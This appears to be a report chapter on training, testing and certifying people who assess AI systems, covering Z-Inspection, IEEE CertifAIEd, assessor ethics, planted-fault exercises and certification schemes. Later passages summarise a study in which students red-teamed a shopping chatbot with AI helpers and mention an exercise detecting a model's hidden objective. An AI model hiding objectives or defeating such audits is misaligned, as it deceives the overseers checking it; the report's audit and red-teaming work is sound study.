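The Dutch province of Friesland used the method on an AI system that reads satellite images to track two invasive grasses, which indicate how much nitrogen is in the soil of nature reserves. Separate groups examined the technology, the ecology and the effect on people's rights. The technical group found that the system was 80% accurate, against 65% for maps made by people, but that it was not ready for use because the training data were too limited and people checked conditions on the ground only once every 12 years. The ecologists doubted that two species were enough. The rights group pointed out that the results could lead to stricter rules for farmers, who do not appear in satellite images of nature reserves.

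If accuracy had been the only test, the system would have done well. The case is good evidence that a mixed team can find different kinds of problem, but it doesn't show that the team found more than a good conventional audit would have.

Z-Inspection also sorts conflicts by whether anyone can resolve them. In a true dilemma, every option means giving up something important. In a practical dilemma, more data or better technology might help. In a false dilemma, at least one option satisfies both values. Leila and Jonas's question about returning workers is partly a practical dilemma, because a trial of extra training might remove the conflict.

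Interoperable Europe acknowledges that the method's results can depend on who is on the team and that the method is hard to apply to large numbers of systems. Many of the experts involved are unpaid volunteers with limited time. The method also does not replace legal advice. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which applied it to a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data, notes that it does not address lawfulness in detail.

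CertifAIEd comes from IEEE, an international organisation for engineers. The course lasts three and a half days and covers criteria for accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. Candidates who pass an exam receive a certificate valid for three years. Non-members pay $1,448 for the self-study course, exam and certificate. The entry requirement is low, since IEEE accepts a year's experience of either AI or project management.

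MBRSG's *Certified Artificial Intelligence Ethics Assurance in Financial Ecosystems* (2025), from a school of government in Dubai, gives the timetable of one such course. The first day introduced AI ethics, the second introduced IEEE's method, and the last two combined a review of the criteria with workshops. That is enough time to learn a vocabulary and try out a procedure. Anyone who wants to lead assessments must also take a practical class on how to scope a project, find out which values matter to the people involved, and write a "Case for Ethics".

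| | Z-Inspection | IEEE CertifAIEd |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A mixed team | A trained individual, who may lead workshops |
| Where it starts | Scenarios of how people will use the system | Four sets of criteria |
| Result | Recommendations that bind nobody | A certificate for the person; with further training and a licence, assessments of products |
| Main strength | Finds problems that one profession would miss | Gives many people a shared procedure quickly |
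| Main weakness | Slow, and dependent on the team and the owner's cooperation | Little practice, and may miss problems outside the four criteria |

A CertifAIEd assessor would probably find the CV-screening tool's gap between women and men, because bias is one of the four subjects. A mixed team with a recruiter and a parent returning to work would be more likely to ask what "suitable" means. The provider could use trained individuals for routine assessments and call in a mixed team for a new product or a dispute like the one between Leila and Jonas.

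### The assessor's own professional ethics

Assessors also have duties to their clients and to the public, but no code of ethics binds all of them. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that a UK consortium is writing a voluntary code and a skills framework. techUK's *One year on* reports that work on both was still under way a year after the government published its plan. ICAEW, the institute for chartered accountants in England and Wales, welcomes the plan's attention to independence, competence and ethics in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, and compares it with the principles of its own code. Because the consortium's code will be voluntary, an assessor who breaks it could probably keep working.

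*Independence* requires assessors to refuse to judge a system they helped to build or accept a fee that depends on the result, and to disclose friendships and job offers before starting. In Friesland, the company that built the system answered the team's questions in interviews but did not join the working groups.

*Confidentiality* can conflict with preventing harm. Suppose an assessor learns at one employer that an update to an AI tool has put women at a disadvantage, and a week later starts work at another employer that uses the same tool. She must not share the first employer's figures. But she can calculate the second employer's impact ratio on her first day, as any careful assessor might, and press the provider to warn all its customers.

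*Candour* means stating what the evidence cannot show, even when the client wants a simple answer. An assessor may have to tell a small employer, for example, that one month's data is not enough to determine whether its tool is fair. Assessors should also make clear which of their statements are ethical judgements, such as "285 places for women is too few", because a client may reasonably reject those.

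Assessors sometimes have to take a finding to someone above the manager who hired them. In the invented example, an assessor reports that the ratio has fallen to 0.76, and the manager asks her to leave the figure out. She should first reply in writing, explaining the harm and asking for the manager's reasons. If the manager insists, she should take the matter to someone senior who does not depend on the product's success, such as a board member, and refuse to sign a report without the figure. If the board also refuses and the harm continues, she should consider going to an authority, after checking what whistleblower law protects.

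The case for taking a concern outside the organization is stronger when the harm is serious, the evidence is good and the people inside have had a fair chance to act. If someone is in immediate danger, there may be no time to try every internal step. Losing an argument is not enough reason to go outside. Jonas should accept the head of recruitment's decision about warehouse jobs even if he thinks it is wrong, because the employer considered his reasons and recorded them. He would have a reason to go further if the employer deleted his objection from the record.

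### Whether ethics training only makes companies look respectable

A company can send its staff on an ethics course, display the certificates and make decisions the same way as before. Some features of the field make this easy. CEN's draft presents ethicists as a competitive advantage as well as a protection against harm. Under a separate IEEE programme, a company pays $499 a year to list a product as "assessed". IEEE states that such an assessment does not meet its requirements for a certified product, but many customers will not know the difference between "assessed" and "certified".

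In the doctoral thesis *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) warns that without established best practice, a claim that a system has been audited may do more harm than good by creating a false sense of security. Mökander spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca, which funded the research, as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. Mökander concludes that such audits have significant limitations but, if well designed, can help organisations find and reduce some ethical risks.

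*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) argues more confidently that Z-Inspection exposes ethical tensions that formal box-ticking would hide, and that it has improved system design. It supports this with research by Zicari and colleagues, who have an interest in the method's success. Friesland's team did report that a system was not ready, which would have been unlikely if the exercise were purely for show.

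Training can at most improve the advice assessors give, and only experiments can show by how much. Whether better advice changes anything depends on the people who receive it, so an organisation should record what happens to each recommendation. Suppose managers accept 11 of the 20 recommendations that the provider's assessors make in a year. If those 11 cost nothing and the nine that managers rejected would all have cost money or delayed a launch, the assessors have changed very little, even though managers accepted most of their recommendations. Publishing such a breakdown gives outsiders a better reason to trust a company than a list of certificates does.

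### Whether it imposes the trainer's values

Ethics courses teach particular values, which trainees may not share. CEN's standard calls for a strong understanding of "European values and fundamental rights". Z-Inspection's developers added two requirements to the EU's seven, and one of the two additions concerns respect for the values of modern Western democracy. A trainer who thinks employers should do more for carers could easily teach students that Jonas is right.

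However, leaving ethics out of the training would not make assessment neutral. The way the CV-screening tool treats career breaks already reflects a judgement about them, and an engineer who tests the tool with a single fairness measure has chosen one idea of fairness over others, perhaps without knowing it. An assessor who has learned several ideas of fairness can at least recognise that choice and question it. Users of Z-Inspection can also replace the EU's framework with another, such as UNESCO's or the OECD's.

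Trainers can reduce their influence by marking the reasoning instead of the conclusion. They can ask each trainee to write the strongest case for the view the trainee rejects, then have someone who holds that view judge whether the case is fair. A trainee who agrees with Leila should be able to pass with a trainer who agrees with Jonas.

Some values should stay fixed. If a local employer and most of its customers would prefer women to stay at home, an assessor should understand that view but give it no weight in ranking applicants. No course should pass an assessor who would hide a finding because the client asked.

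## Preparing engineers to assess, and checking that an assessor is competent

In the invented example, the provider of the CV-screening tool moves one of its engineers into the team that assesses the tool. She has never studied law or ethics, but she can read usage logs, design a test that isolates one change, and trace a fault to the update that caused it. Those skills were needed to run the same 2,000 applications through two saved versions of the tool and show that an update had left women with 25 fewer top-ten places.

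Some of an engineer's habits will interfere with assessment. For example, an engineer who finds a fault wants to repair it at once, which can destroy the evidence. Lawyers and ethicists who become assessors have different gaps.

| Background | What people usually bring | What they commonly lack | How the gap could show in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Reading logs, designing tests, tracing causes | Legal thresholds, interviewing, value judgements, audit discipline | Repairs a fault before saving a copy of the system |
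| Law | Interpreting duties, keeping records, handling confidential material | Statistics, and a sense of how software fails | Accepts an impact ratio of 0.85 without asking how many applicants it leaves out |
| Ethics | Noticing who is affected, comparing values, giving reasons | Measurement, and knowing what engineers can change | Asks for a ranking that is equal on every measure of fairness, which arithmetic rules out |

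Audit discipline means stating what you examined and what you did not, applying the criteria agreed at the start, and keeping records that let someone else repeat the work. Engineers often keep such records for code but not for conversations or decisions. *Mind the Ethics!* (2025) describes a study by Leça and colleagues in which software professionals applying the principles of responsible AI paid attention to equity and inclusion but tended to ignore or misinterpret transparency and accountability. An engineer with these habits might calculate the impact ratio correctly but never record who decided to accept it.

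Interviewing is a separate skill. A rejected applicant can't answer "Did the tool misread your CV?" because he never saw the ranking. The engineer will learn more by asking him to describe what happened from the day he applied.

### One broadly trained assessor or a mixed team

A small company may have to train one person in everything. This costs less, and it can also catch faults that a separate engineer and lawyer could both miss. For example, someone who understands both the logs and the law may notice that the software deletes its logs after three months when the law requires keeping them for six. But a person trained broadly will still be an expert in only one field, and nobody else on the job will notice her mistakes in the others.

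ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) reports a panel discussion in which Cari Miller, founder of the Center for Inclusive Change, called AI assurance a "team sport". She divided it into assessing an organisation's oversight of its AI, the system's performance and the system's design. In her view, assessing performance requires a data scientist, while an organisational psychologist might be suited to assessing oversight. The system's use also matters, because a hiring tool and a cancer-detection tool fail in different ways.

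*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) quotes a radiology project's advice that a radiologist and a data scientist should sit together for hours and read every case where the AI failed. A data scientist working alone could count the errors but might need the radiologist to identify which ones would harm a patient, and the radiologist might need the data scientist to see what the misread images had in common as data.

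When a team assesses an AI system, it can happen that no one is clearly responsible for the work. Davis and her co-authors reviewed 58 documents about audits of how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. About two thirds described audits shared among several roles, and it was usually unclear who led the audit and who answered for the result. A mixed team therefore needs one named person who signs the report.

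It also needs some common ground, or the members can't check each other. Whatever their profession, all of them should be able to:

- explain what a figure such as an impact ratio leaves out, and how far chance could move it;
- preserve evidence before anyone changes the system;
- tell the provider from the deployer, and recognise when to call a lawyer;
- listen to an affected person without suggesting the answer;
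- write a finding that keeps facts, estimates and value judgements apart;
- name the person who can stop the system, and disclose their own conflicts of interest.

The engineer could learn all of this in a few months, and she would then know when she needed a lawyer.

### Whether training changes what people do

Training can change what people know, what they say they would do, and what they actually do. Researchers can measure knowledge and stated intentions in a classroom. Actual behavior matters most to the people an AI system affects, but it is the hardest to observe.

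An early experiment tested a code of ethics instead of a course. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, publishes the code and updated it in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would act in 11 situations. Most of the situations came from questions programmers had posted on an online forum, and the rest from an earlier study of business students.

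All the participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were central to the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was central to it, and showed them a short version of the code with a link to the full text. For each situation, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

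Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars cut their emissions only when their software detected an official test. In that situation, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

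That is 43% against 38%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer to 24 more, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a general reminder. Reading a code for a few minutes is also hardly training. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that emailing staff a list of principles is enough to train them.

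The difference was larger between students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal and those who did not. None of the 19 who mentioned it said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). But students were not randomly assigned to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics, so the result is only a weak reason to teach with real cases.

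Later work has measured knowledge and attitudes. *Mind the Ethics!* reports that Pant and colleagues taught students through interactive scenarios and significantly improved their understanding of ethical dilemmas in software work. This is a gain in knowledge, and someone who understands a dilemma can still do what the manager wants.

*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) examined whether people's attitudes were related to having had ethics training in computing. Those with training scored higher on scales for personal effectiveness (a coefficient of 0.30, where 0 would mean no relation) and for how responsive they thought the system was (0.27). The relation with valuing marginalised people's perspectives was weak (0.08) and not statistically significant. This analysis can't show that the training caused the differences, since confident people may be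 more likely to take such a course. Confidence would also help an assessor contradict a manager whether or not the assessor was right.

None of these studies observed anyone at work or tested legal training. The closest evidence about conduct is the New York comparison, in which state auditors found at least 17 potential violations where the city's reviewers had found one. But the two teams may have differed in the time they had and the procedures they followed, as well as in skill. It is therefore unknown how much training improves an assessor's conduct, or whether the effect lasts.

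A company could test whether its training works by training engineers at different times. Suppose it has 20 engineers to train. It randomly picks ten to train in January and trains the other ten in July. All 20 agree in advance to occasional unannounced tests. Between January and July, a colleague inserts the same harmless faults into documents that both groups review, and records who reports them and who drops a finding when a manager objects. With ten people in each group, only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance, but several companies could pool their results.

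### An illustrative training sequence

The sequence below is an illustration for the invented provider's engineer. Its durations are guesses, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Stage | What she does | What she has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Cases (four weeks) | Works through real failures from the original documents, and writes down her own decision before reading what happened | That she can say who could be harmed, which laws might apply and what evidence is missing |
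| First supervised assessment (one month) | Follows an experienced assessor, takes the notes and drafts minor findings | Records that another person can follow |
| Two more supervised assessments (four months) | Leads part of the work, including interviews with recruiters and rejected applicants | Findings that hold up when the supervisor checks them |
| Exercise with planted faults (one week) | Assesses a copy of the system alone | Enough of the faults, few false reports, and every severe fault |
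| Refreshers (yearly, and after a major change in technology or law) | Studies the change and repeats a shorter exercise | That she can apply what is new |

The cases work best if the trainee has to make a decision before learning the outcome. For GPT-4o, she would read the favourable test results and the experienced testers' doubts, write down whether she would release the model, and then read what users found.

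A lawyer or ethicist would need a different start. On ICAEW's panel, Gareth James, a partner at the accounting firm EY, said that anyone who assures an AI system should at least have used such systems and been involved in building them. EY tries AI on its own internal systems before offering it to clients, which lets staff who are not developers see how a system is built. A lawyer at the provider could spend the first month helping to build a small ranking tool, and would learn how many arbitrary choices go into one.

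Practitioners broadly support training of this kind. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) draws 43 requirements from the research literature for auditing whether AI systems keep working acceptably when conditions change. Two of them cover knowledge and skills, and call for skills from several fields and role-specific training for everyone, with regular updates and possibly simulated failures. The requirements were rated by 128 practitioners, and 83% of the ratings for these two were favourable.

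The ratings are weak evidence that such training works. Forty percent of the practitioners had less than a year's experience assessing or auditing robustness, more than half were under 25, and fewer than a quarter had monitored robustness after deployment. They judged whether the requirements seemed relevant and practical, and nobody has yet tested them in real audits.

Even without that survey, there is a case for refreshers, because changes in the law or the technology can make training out of date. In July 2026 the EU changed who may use data on ethnicity to correct bias, so an engineer who had finished her training in June would have given an employer the wrong answer on that question. Similarly, if the provider lets the CV-screening tool write to applicants as well as rank them, an assessor who has only examined rankings won't know what to look for in the messages.

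### Scoring an exercise with planted faults

For the invented exercise, a colleague collects 100 items about the CV-screening tool, such as log extracts, test results, complaints and contracts. He plants a fault in 16 of them and locks away the list of faults. He works on a copy of the tool, because a fault planted in the live one could keep a real applicant from getting an interview. The engineer does not know how many faults there are.

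She reports 20 faults, of which 12 are on the list of planted faults and 8 are false. *Recall* is the share of the planted faults that she found, 12 ÷ 16 = 75%. *Precision* is the share of her reports that were right, 12 ÷ 20 = 60%.

Either figure alone would be easy to manipulate. She would have scored 100% for recall if she had reported all 100 items, but her precision would have been 16%. She could have scored 100% for precision by reporting only the fault she was surest of, with a recall of 6%. In real work, low recall leaves people exposed to faults that nobody has noticed, while low precision wastes the time of those who investigate, and after enough false reports they stop taking her seriously. If each false report takes a colleague a day to investigate, her eight have used up more than a week and a half of working time.

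Her overall score also hides a pattern.

| Kind of fault | Example | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The tool skips the second column of a two-column CV | 6 | 6 |
| Statistical | A yearly impact ratio hides a fall in the last three months | 4 | 4 |
| Legal | An employer sent the provider a list of applicants with their ethnic groups | 3 | 1 |
| Human | A complaint shows that a blind applicant could not use the complaints form | 3 | 1 |

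She found all ten faults of the kinds she knew, but only two of the other six. She needs practice with legal documents and complaints, not another course on testing. Until she has had that practice, she should work with someone who is good at both.

Some faults matter more than others, so the colleague should decide before the exercise which ones the assessor has to find. If one of the four she missed was another person's criminal conviction on an applicant's record, she should not pass, however high her recall. The markers also need to check her eight apparently false reports before counting them against her, because the original material may have contained real faults that nobody knew about. If two of the eight describe real faults, her precision rises to 70%.

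Sixteen faults are too few to measure an assessor's recall precisely. If she finds 12 of them, the 95% interval for her true recall runs from about 50% to 90%. A second exercise with 16 different faults and the same result would narrow it to between 58% and 87%. If an organisation ranks its assessors on one exercise, differences of a few percentage points are mostly due to chance.

Her precision will also be lower at work than in an exercise full of faults. She wrongly reported 8 of the 84 sound items, a little under 10%. Suppose only 2 of 100 items have a fault in an ordinary month. At the same rates, she would find 1.5 of them on average and wrongly report about nine sound items, so her precision would be 14%. Some exercises should therefore contain very few faults, and one might contain none.

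An assessor's access can matter as much as their skill. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A company that compares two candidates should give them the same access. If neither has the training data and both miss a fault that only the data could reveal, the result does not show that they lack skill.

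### When AI helps the assessor

AI tools can search for faults much faster than a person can, so a trainee has to learn to use them without letting them judge for her. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students to look for failures in a shopping chatbot. Most had never tried to break an AI system. They worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI helpers, and about half had the helpers first. One helper suggested messages to send to the chatbot, another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and the third drafted the report.

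Students' average success rate rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. They also tried more kinds of attack, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. Even the messages they wrote themselves did better while help was available, perhaps because the suggestions had given them ideas. One drawback, which several students noticed, was that they began to imitate the suggestions. The benefit was uneven, and 35 of the 71 students had no success with or without help.

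The students themselves decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and the helper's flags may have influenced them, so part of the increase may come from how they judged the attempts rather than how the chatbot behaved. Expert judges who did not know which attempts had involved AI could have helped distinguish these two effects.

The students rarely disagreed with the helpers. They submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. The second helper flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges, and the student recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those. Yet the students counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful. By the students' own judgment, at least four in five of the flags were false, and they apparently kept the helper's label even when they did not think the attack had worked.

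The helpers ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. Current models are far more capable, so a newer helper would probably raise fewer false flags. But people may not check its work more carefully, and an assessor who has agreed with a tool 50 times in a row is not well prepared to notice its first serious mistake.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online shopping. One said the job was becoming one of managing the AI agents that do the testing. The practitioners wanted to know how recent the suggested attacks were, and to be able to repeat a successful attack after the system was repaired. Assessors who rely on AI agents therefore also have to evaluate those agents.

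The invented provider could build this into its exercise. The engineer would record her own verdict on each item before seeing the AI's. Her colleague would also plant mistakes in the AI's output, for example five incorrect flags among 20, and count how many of the five she rejects, because an assessor who accepts all 20 flags adds nothing to the tool.

### Certificates for people and for auditing organisations

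Customers usually ask for a certificate to check that an assessor is competent, but certificates cover different things. A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 for the way it manages AI. According to Miller, individuals can qualify as lead implementers or auditors for that standard, which shows clients that they understand conflicts of interest, can plan a targeted evaluation and know which controls to test. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors.

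An employer choosing a CV-screening tool could sensibly ask whether the body that certified the provider meets ISO/IEC 42006. But the certificate would cover the provider's procedures and would not show that the tool ranks women and men fairly.

Training courses also offer certificates, and their sellers have a reason to make them easy to earn. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) pointed to new certificates from the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the International Algorithmic Auditors Association. They warned that competing certifiers might lower their standards to train people faster and more cheaply, and urged governments to set a minimum for training and credentials. They argued from incentives and gave no figures to show that quality had fallen, but the incentive is real, because trainees who want a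 certificate quickly will choose a course that offers one quickly.

A legal minimum could do harm if it applied to everyone involved in an assessment. A blind applicant who tests the complaints form knows things that no course teaches, and requiring a certificate would exclude her. The minimum makes more sense for the person who leads the assessment and signs the report.

Other industries already require a minimum of training for auditors. Davis and colleagues note that outside auditors in aerospace must complete set training in AS9100, the industry's quality standard. Of the 58 AI documents they reviewed, more than half specified no auditor role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

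These figures describe research writing more than commercial practice. The search ended in November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared, and excluded ISO and IEEE standards. About two thirds of the documents proposed a way of auditing rather than reporting a completed audit. But one would expect a proposal to specify who should do the work and what they need to know, and most of these did not.

For auditors of the most advanced models, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with certificates at several levels and endorsements for specialities. An assessor might hold a general certificate and an endorsement in information security. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Separately,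 AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists would pay for published analysis of the quality of audits.

The power to withdraw accreditation seems the most valuable part, because an exam shows only what someone knew on the day. The levels could also depend on performance. In the invented example, a first-level assessor might work only under supervision. She would have to pass two exercises with planted faults before leading an assessment, and a new one every two years to remain eligible.

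### Telling readers who did the assessing

Where no body accredits assessors, readers have to judge them from the report. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report state who the assessors were, including their expertise, their background, how they were chosen and who paid them. This information can go in an existing report, and a team worried about privacy can describe its members as a group.

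The researchers examined 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside organisations. Twelve gave some details of the assessors' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations. Three mentioned how the assessors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, but these reports tended to describe the people whose performance was compared with the model's, rather than the core team. The researchers also interviewed ten experts and learned that people mostly judge assessors informally, by their reputation and earlier work, which favours those who are already well known.

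In the invented example, the auditor's published summary could state that the team consisted of two engineers, a lawyer and a former recruiter, that none of them had worked for the provider, and that the 400 employers paid for the audit through their licence fees. It could also give the team's recall and precision in its latest exercise. Readers could not check most of this themselves, so the summary would be more credible if an accreditation body had confirmed it.

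### Too few people to do the work

Rao and colleagues list hiring and training qualified AI experts, and the cost of staff and computing power, among the barriers to every kind of monitoring. Faveri and colleagues expected competition for qualified auditors to make audits slower and more expensive. Miller described her training as self-driven and told ICAEW's panel, "There's no university course for this."

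Short courses are tempting because experienced assessors are scarce. If a country has 50 of them and each can supervise two trainees a year, it gains 100 assessors a year, while a four-day course could certify thousands of people. Those people might be able to recognise and report a problem, which is useful, but nobody would have watched them carry out an assessment.

Governments can pay for training, as Faveri and colleagues suggest. Organisations can also share people who are already trained. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors who lack a speciality subcontract that work or form a consortium. For example, five small software companies could jointly hire one lawyer, who would spend a day a week at each and answer urgent questions from all of them. The companies would have to agree in advance what information about each company she must keep from the others.

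Some assessments will still go ahead without a skill they need. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that the auditors then state how the missing expertise limits their conclusions. If the provider's engineer has no lawyer and no one trained to interview applicants, she can still test the tool. She should state in her report that nobody qualified has examined whether the employers' criteria are lawful, and that nobody has asked the rejected applicants what happened to them.
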